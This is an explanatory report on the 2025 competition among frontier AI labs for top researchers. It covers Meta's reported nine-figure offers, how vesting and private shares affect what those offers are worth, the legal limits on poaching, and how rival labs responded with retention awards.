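# The 2025 talent war among frontier AI labs: pay offers, poaching and the limits of money

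## How top AI researchers are paid, and why they can leave

The 2025 AI talent war was a contest among a handful of companies for the researchers and engineers who build the most capable AI models. In mid-2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offered pay packages that news reports put at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and its rivals responded with raises and bonuses. Some of the people Meta approached accepted, others refused, and several who accepted have since left. Their choices bear on how far money can sway people who could work almost anywhere, and how much depends on an employer's mission, working conditions or a say in the company's decisions.

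### The people and the labs

The number of top AI researchers depends on how they are defined. Eight sources in a May 2025 Reuters report, *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*, put it at anything from a few dozen to around a thousand. The wider profession is much larger. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. Only a fraction of them can have played a real part in training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and a fair guess is a few hundred to a few thousand.

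Much of what these people know is not in any published paper. Training a large model means running one computation for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Someone who has done it several times has learned which mixtures of data help, how to tell a passing instability from a failing run, and which techniques work on a small model but not on a large one. A lab without that knowledge can rediscover it, but each mistake uses up computing time, and hiring people who have already done the work is quicker. Labs also publish less than they did. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in late 2023 of "10,000x engineer/researchers", a play on the saying that the best programmers are ten times as good as the average. Nobody has measured any such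 ratio, but the belief that the best researchers are worth far more than the average helps explain how much labs offer them.

The companies that compete for them are frontier labs, which train the most capable models, and a few start-ups that hope to join them:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models.
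- Google DeepMind, with headquarters in London, is the AI laboratory of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta gathered its 2025 recruits in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- xAI, Musk's own AI company, makes the Grok models and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.
- Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are start-ups that two former OpenAI executives founded, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology chief Mira Murati.

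### What a pay package contains

A pay package is the total value of an offer over its term, usually four years. In a large package, salary is the smallest part. Meta pays research engineers up to $440,000 a year in base salary, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025), a Fortune article drafted with the help of generative AI and checked by an editor. A signing bonus is cash for joining, and nearly all the rest is equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to shares.

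This equity vests, or becomes the employee's, in instalments. Most technology companies also set a cliff, a minimum period of service before any of it vests. The cliff is usually a year, after which the first quarter of the equity vests at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). A contract can add performance conditions, so that part of the equity vests only if the company's share price or the employee's work reaches a target.

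A hypothetical offer of "$100 million over four years" to a researcher might consist of a salary of $500,000 a year ($2 million in all), a signing bonus of $8 million, and shares worth $90 million on the day she signs. A quarter of the shares vest after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. The table shows how much she would have received, before tax, if she left at various points. In the right-hand column, the share price halves soon after she joins and stays there.

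| She leaves after | Share price unchanged | Share price halves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 1 year | $31 million | $19.75 million |
| 2 years | $54 million | $31.5 million |
| 4 years | $100 million | $55 million |

The shares that vest at the end of her twelfth month are worth $22.5 million at the original price. If she leaves after eleven months and her contract makes her repay the signing bonus for leaving within the first year, as many do, she keeps less than half a million dollars. If half of the shares depend on a target that the company misses, she receives $55 million over four full years, even if the share price doesn't change. A different lab could offer "$100 million" with a signing bonus of $50 million and $48 million in shares, and she would then have $62.5 million after one year, twice as much as under the first offer. So a headline figure means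 little without the split between cash and shares, the vesting schedule and the conditions.

Labs have changed these terms to compete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and that xAI made a similar change that summer. OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks "without fear of being let go" before they received their first equity, according to the Journal, as quoted in Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). If the invented researcher's shares had vested monthly from the start, she would leave after eleven months with about $29 million instead of $8.5 million. Sources told Reuters that Google DeepMind shortened vesting on some stock packages from four years to three.

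### Listed and private shares

The table counts vested shares as money, which is roughly accurate for Meta and Google. Their shares are publicly traded, so employees can check their value each day and soon sell them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private in 2025. A private company's share price comes from its latest funding round, in which a few investors agree on a valuation, and employees usually cannot sell their shares unless the company arranges a sale.

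Staff at private labs usually sell their shares through a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy them at a set price. At the end of 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, a source told Fortune (Goldman, 2024). In February 2026 Anthropic was preparing a tender offer for some of its staff that would value the company at $350 billion or more, an unnamed source said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Between these sales, the wealth exists only on paper. At a private lab, the hypothetical researcher would finish her first year with $8.5 million in cash and $22.5 million in shares that she might be unable to sell.

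Employees can also cash out when their company lists on the stock market. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. SpaceX had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, but its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Shares can still lose value after a listing. Pau noted in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* (November 2026) that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it went public, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

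People accept these drawbacks because the shares can rise in value. Suppose a lab grants shares worth $9 million when investors value it at $30 billion. If its valuation reaches $90 billion, and new investors have not diluted the existing shares, the grant is worth $27 million. A colleague who joins then and receives $9 million in shares has missed that rise. Recruits understood this well before 2025. According to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, OpenAI was offering researchers $5 million to $10 million a year in late 2023, mostly in stock, and they had to join before a share sale then under way closed, because stock granted afterwards would carry the higher valuation. An offer in Meta shares and an offer in a private lab's shares could therefore have the same headline value but end up worth different amounts, and which was better became clear only later.

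### Giving up pay for a better job

People also take jobs for reasons other than pay. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up to get job features she values, or the extra pay she demands to accept features she dislikes. Suppose one lab offers a researcher $10 million a year to work on a product someone else has chosen, and another offers $7 million and lets her pick her own project. If she takes the second job, the freedom is worth at least $3 million a year to her. If the first lab would have had to offer $12 million to change her mind, her differential is $5 million, but an outsider who sees only her choice can infer only the $3 million minimum.

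Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that several employers tried to recruit him in 2023, and that he chose OpenAI because it would commit people and computing power to the work he wanted to do. "It was actually financially not the best option that I had," he said.

Equity makes it hard for outsiders to judge a researcher's motives in such cases. Someone who turns down $10 million in Meta shares for $7 million in a private lab's shares may value the lab's mission at $3 million a year. Or she may expect the private shares to triple, and so not think she is giving up anything.

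### Why moving is easy

Most of the frontier labs have their main offices in California, where an employer cannot slow a departure with a non-compete, a contract term that bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time. The ban dates from an 1872 statute, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Extends Prohibition on Noncompete Agreements* (2024). California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) now voids any non-compete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions that mainly concern the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has treated such a clause as unenforceable wherever the employee signed it, and an employee can sue a company that tries to use one, according to another law firm, LCW.

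In England, by contrast, courts may uphold a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has reportedly held some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months, during which they draw their normal salary and do no work (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). A year of paid leave also protects the lab, because the field can go through several generations of models in that time, and a good part of what the researcher knows goes out of date before a rival can use it.

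Employers could get around California's rule by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, as some of Silicon Valley's largest companies once did. In *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop...*, the US Department of Justice (2010) announced a settlement with Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. From 2005 onwards, their senior executives had made a series of deals, mostly in pairs, not to "cold call" employees who had not applied for a job. Apple kept a "Do Not Call List", and Pixar's executives told their personnel staff to keep a paper trail. The department argued that the deals deprived employees of information and better job offers, and interfered with the way competition sets pay. The settlement banned the six companies for five years from making any agreement that limited recruiting, which went further than the conduct in the complaint. They admitted no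 wrongdoing, and Google maintained that there was no evidence its policy had affected wages, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*. The department later obtained a similar settlement from eBay (*Justice Department Requires eBay to End Anticompetitive “No Poach” Hiring Agreements*). An agreement among today's labs to hold down researchers' pay would invite the same legal action.

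Trade-secret law still limits what researchers can take to a rival. They may take their skills but not their old employer's confidential documents, and courts decide where the line is. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI over how it recruits. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

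That leaves money as an employer's main hold on its staff, chiefly through unvested equity. The hypothetical researcher who resigns after two years gives up $45 million in equity at the original share price. A rival that wants to hire her has to make up some or all of that sum, which is one reason offers to established researchers are so high. Her employer can make hiring her more expensive still with a retention grant, which is extra cash or equity for staying. When a few leading OpenAI researchers showed interest in joining Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI offered them $2 million in cash and at least $20 million in additional equity, two sources told Reuters, and some had to stay only one more year to collect the whole bonus.

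### Pay before 2025

AI researchers were highly paid before ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a non-profit and had to publish its tax filings, which give an unusually reliable record of what it paid in 2016, its first full year. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reported that Sutskever received more than $1.9 million. Ian Goodfellow, who had invented a technique for generating realistic images, received more than $800,000 for ten months or less, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel received $425,000 for about half a year. All three sums included signing bonuses. OpenAI employed 52 people that year and spent a little over $7 million on pay and benefits, roughly a quarter of which went to Sutskever.

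These figures were low for the market because a non-profit could not give its staff stock options. "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI," Sutskever told Metz, adding that others had done the same. By his account, the lower pay was a compensating differential, though nobody has published the rival offers. Neither the pay nor the mission kept everyone at OpenAI. Goodfellow returned to Google after eleven months, Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy joined Tesla, whose chief executive, Musk, was still on OpenAI's board.

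By 2018, lesser-known AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, pay at the top of the market rose further above the rest. In April 2024, Musk complained that OpenAI was recruiting Tesla's engineers with "massive compensation offers", Fortune (2024) reported. He had just moved one of those engineers, Ethan Knight, from Tesla to xAI. By May 2025, leading OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million, unnamed sources told Reuters. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $542,000 in salary and equity at the time. Meta made its offers a few weeks later.

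## What was offered in 2025, and how reliable the figures are

None of the companies has published a contract from the 2025 hiring campaign. The figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and from executives who had reasons to make the offers sound larger or smaller than they were. Several of the best-known sums are also maximums that a recruit would receive only by staying for years while the employer's share price rose.

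### From $20 million a year to the Scale AI deal

Reuters reported in May 2025, in an article carried by Gulf Times, that Google DeepMind had offered some top researchers $20 million a year, the highest figure in the report. That claim came from unnamed sources, and Google declined to comment. The same sources said that Google had given AI researchers extra shares outside its usual round of grants. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had paid at least $1 million each to researchers who agreed to stay after receiving offers from ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice start-up.

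Meta needed people more urgently than its rivals did. Its Llama models, which outside developers could download and adapt, had done well in 2023 and 2024, but *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Llama 4 flopped in April 2025. Critics said the release was rushed and the test scores were possibly inflated, and Meta seemed to be falling behind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The company had reorganised its AI teams several times in two years and was losing staff. Boris Cherny, for instance, had left for Anthropic, where he created the programming tool Claude Code.

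In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was reportedly meeting candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto to recruit a 50-person team that would pursue "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence (Fortune, 2025). Two sources told Newcomer, a technology newsletter, that Meta's offers to people with experience of building generative models ranged from $8 million over four years, or $2 million a year, to $20 million a year. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said he had heard of three cases in one week in which Meta lost researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic despite offering them more than $2 million a year.

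The much larger sums may have started with a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. According to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Keegan's *$1B?*, Zuckerberg asked what it would take to hire Chen and mentioned a couple of hundred million dollars, or even a billion. Chen turned him down. The Journal suggested that this might have given Zuckerberg the idea for his later offers, which is plausible but hard to verify.

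On 12 June Meta announced its largest commitment, an investment in Scale AI, a start-up that organises contractors to label training data for AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale put the investment at $14.3 billion and its own value at more than $29 billion, and that Meta received 49% of the company. The shares carry no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Alexandr Wang, Scale's 28-year-old co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta to lead its superintelligence effort. Meta confirmed the investment and the hire but disclosed no financial terms. RTÉ reported that, according to a source briefed on the discussions, securing Wang was the main reason for the deal.

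Meta's $14.3 billion bought 49% of Scale, a stake worth about $14.2 billion at the company's $29 billion valuation, so the sum was not Wang's price. The payment for Wang and the few colleagues who came with him was whatever Meta overpaid for the stake, if anything, and nobody outside the deal can calculate that amount. Bort and Temkin (2025) report in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* that Scale distributed Meta's money to its shareholders as a cash dividend, and they thought Wang's share was probably more than $100 million. If the whole sum went to shareholders in proportion to their holdings, each 1% of Scale brought in about $143 million. Wang's payout was a return on a company he had helped to found, so it is weak evidence of what Meta would pay an employee.

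### The dispute over $100 million signing bonuses

Five days after the Scale announcement, Sam Altman said on his brother Jack's podcast that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". He said the offers included $100 million signing bonuses and even higher yearly pay, but that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted. The claim spread quickly through articles such as *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers* (Shibu, 2025).

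Altman knew which of his staff had offers, so he was well placed to know the terms. But he also stood to gain from a high figure, because it flattered the people who had refused and made anyone who left look motivated by money. His boast about the best people soon looked doubtful, because Meta had hired four more OpenAI researchers by the end of June, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025).

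Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded to Altman at a staff meeting on 26 June, and a recording or account of it reached The Verge. The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) reports that he called Altman's statements "dishonest" and exaggerated. Bosworth conceded that a few very senior people had received offers on that scale, but said these were whole packages with several components and that Altman was wrong to suggest everyone was getting one. "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot," he told the staff. He also said Altman was making counter-offers to keep people, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*.

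Bosworth was no more neutral than Altman, since he was speaking to thousands of Meta employees who had not received such offers and might ask why. Lucas Beyer gave better evidence the same day. He was one of three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office and were now moving to Meta. "No, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news," he wrote on X. Beyer knew his own terms, but he denied only a $100 million signing bonus and did not say how large the packages were.

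Most of the disagreement is about what the money was for and how many people were offered it. Bort and Temkin pointed out that a package of $100 million over four years would not have been unusual for a senior leader at Meta, because most of the company's named officers had earned between $20 million and almost $24 million a year for some time. It was new, however, for researchers to be able to earn as much as the people who ran the company. Meta did pay signing bonuses, but no one has produced evidence of one worth $100 million. Bloomberg, as quoted by 9to5Mac, later reported that packages at Meta Superintelligence Labs consisted of salary, a signing bonus and shares, and that shares were the largest part but the cash was often significant.

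At the start of July, Wired reported the highest offers yet, saying that Meta had offered researchers up to $300 million over four years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that total pay could exceed $100 million in the first year alone. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said such statements were false, according to the newsletter article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Many outlets repeated the $300 million figure, including Calcalist in *Zuckerberg reportedly offers $300 million packages to lure OpenAI staff*, but they cited Wired and had no sources of their own, so their reports add no evidence for it.

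Accounts of the terms also conflict. Lutz wrote that the shares in these top packages often vested immediately, which would make them nearly as good as cash. Bloomberg described very different terms for the best-documented package, Ruoming Pang's.

### Pang, Deitke and Tulloch

Pang had led the team at Apple that built its main AI models. Meta confirmed in early July that it had hired him, and Bloomberg first put his pay at tens of millions of dollars a year, then at more than $200 million over several years. Most of it was in shares. He would collect the full amount only if he stayed long enough and Meta's share price met certain targets, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. AppleInsider noted that the package was in line with those of other major recruits to the new division, and that signing bonuses there could be larger for people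 who had to give up shares in a start-up. Apple chose not to match the offer, which exceeded the pay of all its top leaders except the chief executive.

Matt Deitke was 24 and had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. He had worked on Molmo, an AI system that handles images and text, at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and then co-founded a start-up called Vercept. He turned down about $125 million from Meta to stay with Vercept, two people close to the talks told the New York Times. Zuckerberg then met him, and Meta doubled the offer to as much as $250 million in cash and shares over four years, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. Deitke accepted the new offer, which could pay up to $100 million in the first year, according to a Times report cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*.

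If those terms are right, Altman's $100 million figure was close to what Meta would pay at least one researcher in the first year, though Altman had called it a signing bonus and Deitke's figure includes shares. The remaining $150 million would average $50 million a year over the next three years. These sums are all upper limits, so Deitke could have received considerably less under the same terms.

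The largest offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had spent years at Facebook. Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, reported that Zuckerberg first tried to buy the start-up. After Mira Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. He offered Tulloch, who declined, a billion-dollar package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years "with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance", according to people familiar with the matter.

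Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". He added that the value of any package depended on the share price rising, and that Meta had no interest in buying Thinking Machines. Wired had separately reported that several of the start-up's staff received offers of between $200 million and more than $1 billion. Stone replied to that story that Meta had approached only a handful of people and that "while there was one sizeable offer, the details are off", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). Meta therefore acknowledged making a large offer to someone at Thinking Machines, but disputed the amount without giving another figure.

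Stone's remark about the share price also helps explain how such a large figure could arise. Ordinary shares keep their value if the price doesn't change, so if the value of Tulloch's package depended on a rise, it may have included stock options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, or shares he would receive only if Meta's stock reached a target. Suppose a company gives a researcher options to buy a million shares at $700 each. The options are worth $700 million if the share price doubles, but nothing if it is still $700 when they expire. Someone who wanted the offer to sound large could quote the $700 million, and a company spokesman could honestly call that figure ridiculous. Nobody has published the terms of Tulloch's offer, so this is only one possible way to reconcile the two accounts.

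Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025. Thinking Machines confirmed that he had left, but the terms of his new job were undisclosed, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. They were still unknown when he reportedly left Meta in September 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta*. The $1.5 billion figure was the reported maximum of an earlier offer that he refused, so it doesn't show what Meta paid him.

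For each offer, the table lists what reporters or rivals said, what a party to the offer confirmed, and what Meta or a recruit denied.

| Offer | Reported | Confirmed | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Google DeepMind researchers | $20 million a year (Reuters, unnamed sources) | Nothing; Google declined to comment | No public denial |
| Alexandr Wang and the Scale AI stake | $14.3 billion for 49%; hiring Wang was the main aim (one unnamed source) | Scale confirmed the sum; Meta confirmed the investment and the hire | No public denial; Wang's own pay is unknown |
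| OpenAI researchers | $100 million signing bonuses (Altman) | Bosworth said a few senior leaders had offers on that scale | Bosworth denied that these were signing bonuses or widespread; Beyer denied that he and two colleagues got one |
| Meta's top packages | Up to $300 million over four years (Wired) | No specific package | Stone said the reports were false |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million over several years (Bloomberg) | Meta confirmed the hire | No specific denial |
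| Matt Deitke | Up to $250 million over four years (New York Times, two unnamed sources) | Deitke said he had joined | No specific denial |
| Thinking Machines staff | $200 million to more than $1 billion each (Wired) | Stone acknowledged "one sizeable offer" | Stone said the details were wrong |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years (Wall Street Journal) | That he later joined Meta, on undisclosed terms | Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

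The evidence that Meta offered some people more than $100 million is strong. Bloomberg, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Wired each reported offers of that size, in several cases to different people, and Bosworth conceded that a few leaders had received them. The exact amounts are less certain, because recruits and their friends may quote the most that an offer could be worth, and reporters can rarely check the conditions. The $250 million for Deitke and the $200 million for Pang are more credible than the $1.5 billion for Tulloch, because Meta didn't specifically deny them and both men took the jobs.

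Some figures have much weaker support. In July 2025 Daniel Francis, founder of the start-up Abel, wrote on X that he had heard of an offer of $1.25 billion over four years. ITC.ua then reported, based on his post, that an engineer had refused the largest offer in the history of AI. Francis did not name the engineer or say who had told him. He may have heard a version of the Tulloch offer, but his post is second-hand and can't count as independent support for it.

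### How rivals responded

Chen wrote to OpenAI's staff at the end of June that he felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said that he and Altman were talking to employees who had offers from Meta, and that the company was "recalibrating" pay and looking for creative ways to reward its best people. He would fight to keep everyone, but not "at the price of fairness to others", according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*, which cites a copy of the memo that Wired obtained. The Decoder reported that four of the researchers who had left, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren, Shuchao Bi and Shengjia Zhao, had worked on important models such as o1, o3 and GPT-4.1.

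Chen's limit reflects a problem any employer would face. If OpenAI had matched a $200 million offer to one researcher, colleagues doing similar work for $10 million would have had a strong reason to seek offers of their own. Altman addressed the same problem in a message to researchers a few days later. He wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but Gizmodo pointed out that he also said OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation.

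In early August, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and engineers in certain teams, citing "movement in the market" for AI talent. About 1,000 people, roughly a third of the staff, qualified. The top researchers were to receive several million dollars each and engineers an average of hundreds of thousands, in cash, OpenAI shares or a mixture, according to TechBriefly (2025). NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* gives the same amounts.

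OpenAI spread the award over two years of quarterly payments. A researcher with a $5 million award would get $625,000 a quarter and, if the payments stop when she leaves, would give up $2.5 million by leaving after a year. That is small compared with the offers to Pang and Deitke, but it could keep someone who was tempted by an extra million or two, and the awards went to hundreds of people whom Meta might approach next. The awards were also much smaller than OpenAI's earlier counter-offers to people who were considering Safe Superintelligence. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a newsletter's review of 2025, puts OpenAI's retention bonuses at no more than $1.5 million, which contradicts both the August reports and the earlier ones.

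The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of around 4,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). This is one of the more reliable figures of the talent war because, according to TechSpot, it comes from financial data that OpenAI gave its investors. It also agrees with an earlier Journal report, cited by Nusca, that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay that year, which is $1.5 million each for 4,000 people.

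OpenAI's average stock compensation of $1.5 million per employee was, after adjusting for inflation, six or seven times what Google paid shortly before it went public in 2004, and 34 times the typical figure at 18 other large technology companies before they listed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reproduces figures that put stock pay at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, against an average of about 6% at the other companies.

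The average of $1.5 million may be well above what a typical employee received, because a small number of very large awards can raise it. If 100 researchers had received $20 million each, for example, the other 3,900 people would have averaged just over $1 million. The figure is also the paper value of private shares, not cash.

OpenAI made its offers safer to accept, without making them nominally larger, by abolishing the vesting cliff. But faster vesting also gives employees less reason to stay, because those who already own their shares lose less by leaving.

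OpenAI targeted Google's researchers in a recruiting drive in late 2023, ahead of a share sale that would nearly triple OpenAI's valuation, according to Victor's *OpenAI's New Weapon in Talent War With Google*. Google responded with a special pool of stock for selected DeepMind researchers, Victor reported in *Google's Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab*. The grants could be worth millions and vested in one year instead of the usual four, according to Ben's Bites' *Google takes on OpenAI's high pay offers for AI talent*.

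A $4 million grant on the ordinary schedule gives a researcher $1 million in her first year, and she would lose the other $3 million if she then resigned. On the faster schedule she has all $4 million after twelve months, and Google must make another grant to give her the same incentive to stay. Quick vesting suits an employer that fears losing someone in the coming year and doubts that its rivals' offers will stay so high. The shorter vesting and extra grants that Reuters described in 2025 continued this policy.

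xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta during 2025. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and said xAI's shares had more room to grow. Microsoft took more than 20 people from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google. Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Fortune (2026) observed that the newer start-ups could not afford to match such offers in cash, and that researchers may have seen their shares as riskier than those of Google, Meta or the established labs.

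### Licence-and-hire deals

A large company can also hire a whole group at once through a licence-and-hire deal with their employer. It recruits a start-up's leaders and pays for a licence to the technology or a stake in the business, without buying all of it. The Scale deal was one example. Goldman recounts that Microsoft had used a similar structure to hire Mustafa Suleyman from Inflection, and Amazon to hire leading staff from Adept. Competition authorities find these deals harder to block because they are not formal acquisitions. That mattered to Meta in June 2025. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission was then pursuing the company over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

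The closest precedent for a deal built around one researcher was Google's 2024 agreement with the chatbot company Character.AI. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while at Google. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). He stayed less than two years, leaving for OpenAI in June 2026. As with Scale, the payment covered more than one person's labour, so it can't be read as Shazeer's pay.

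Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers. OpenAI had been negotiating to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, but the sale fell through. The same week, Google hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Google paid a reported $2.4 billion in a deal that included a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology but no stake in the company. Most of the employees stayed at Windsurf.

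In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays for all the shares and usually also has to convert unvested equity into its own shares or pay it out over time. The buyer in a licence-and-hire deal isn't expected to do either. Suppose a start-up distributes $1 billion from such a deal to its shareholders. An engineer who owns 0.05% of the company receives $500,000. A colleague who joined ten months ago on the same terms, with a one-year wait before any equity vests, receives nothing unless the company waives the wait. Both still have jobs, but their remaining equity is in a business whose most valuable people have left.

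The uncertainty at Windsurf lasted a weekend. Cognition, another maker of AI programming tools, agreed to buy what remained of the company and said every employee would share in the proceeds. It also waived the waiting period for new staff and let everyone's equity vest immediately. Much of the employees' protection came from this second buyer, which people left behind at another start-up might not find.

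Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were due to move to Meta, according to Axios. Employees who already owned shares benefited from the dividend, and the company carried on under an interim chief executive, Jason Droege. These deals weaken one of a start-up's main attractions to recruits, the expectation that founders and staff will profit together if a large company wants what they have built. A cautious recruit would now ask what happens to her equity if the founders leave without selling the company.

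### What other researchers earned

Ordinary pay at these companies was high by normal standards but far below the offers that made the news. At Meta in July 2025, research scientists earned from $305,000 a year at mid-level to $581,000 at senior level, with a median of about $400,000, according to Lutz. Software engineers could earn a base salary of up to $480,000, a little more than the maximum for research engineers. Shares and bonuses could double or triple an engineer's pay, so some earned well over $1 million.

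Fore found from OpenAI's job advertisements that salaries for many posts there started above $200,000, before equity, in early 2026. Shibu reported that average total pay at the company was $1.13 million in mid-2025, citing Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data largely from employees. That figure is lower than the later average for stock alone. The difference may reflect a different mix of employees, the rise in OpenAI's valuation or different ways of valuing the shares. Tim Tully of Menlo Ventures told Fortune that research scientists at start-ups that had raised several rounds of funding could get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million.

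Deitke's reported maximum of $250 million comes to $62.5 million a year, about 156 times the median for a Meta research scientist. Offers also varied widely among the people Meta was trying to recruit. The lowest offer Newcomer described, $2 million a year, was about five times that median and about a thirtieth of Deitke's maximum. By August, Meta had tried to recruit more than 100 people from OpenAI alone, according to Jin and Hagey, but reporters have linked nine-figure sums to only a handful of named people. Meta probably offered most of the others millions or tens of millions of dollars.

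## The case that pay decides where researchers go

The simplest explanation for where top researchers work is that they go to the employer that pays them most. This would be true only if they cared more about money than anything else a lab can offer, and if some employers had good reason to keep outbidding the rest. The employers' reasons are easier to examine, because several of the people involved explained them in public.

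### The employers' reasoning

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Lessin (2025), in *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook*, that nobody knew whether superintelligence would take three, five or seven years, but that Meta should act as if it would arrive in two or three. A company that believes this will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, he argued, so it makes sense to "do whatever it takes" to get the 50 or 70 top researchers it needs. He said many of the published figures were wrong but didn't dispute that the market was very hot, and he called the cost of recruiting "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment".

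Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that he wanted the smallest group that could "hold the whole thing in their head" to work on superintelligence. By contrast, he said, hundreds or thousands of engineers can improve Instagram or the advertising system at once, because each can test a change without understanding the whole system. In September he compared TBD Lab, the frontier-model team of about 50 people inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, to a boat, and said someone who doesn't pull their weight there has a "huge negative effect" (Fortune, 2025).

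A cap on numbers makes an outstanding researcher worth more. A company with unlimited posts could hire ten able researchers at $5 million each instead of one outstanding researcher at $50 million. If it has only 50 posts, each able recruit takes a place that a better one could have filled. But Zuckerberg gave no evidence for the cap, and OpenAI, which was ahead of Meta at the time, judged that about 1,000 of its researchers and engineers deserved a special award that August.

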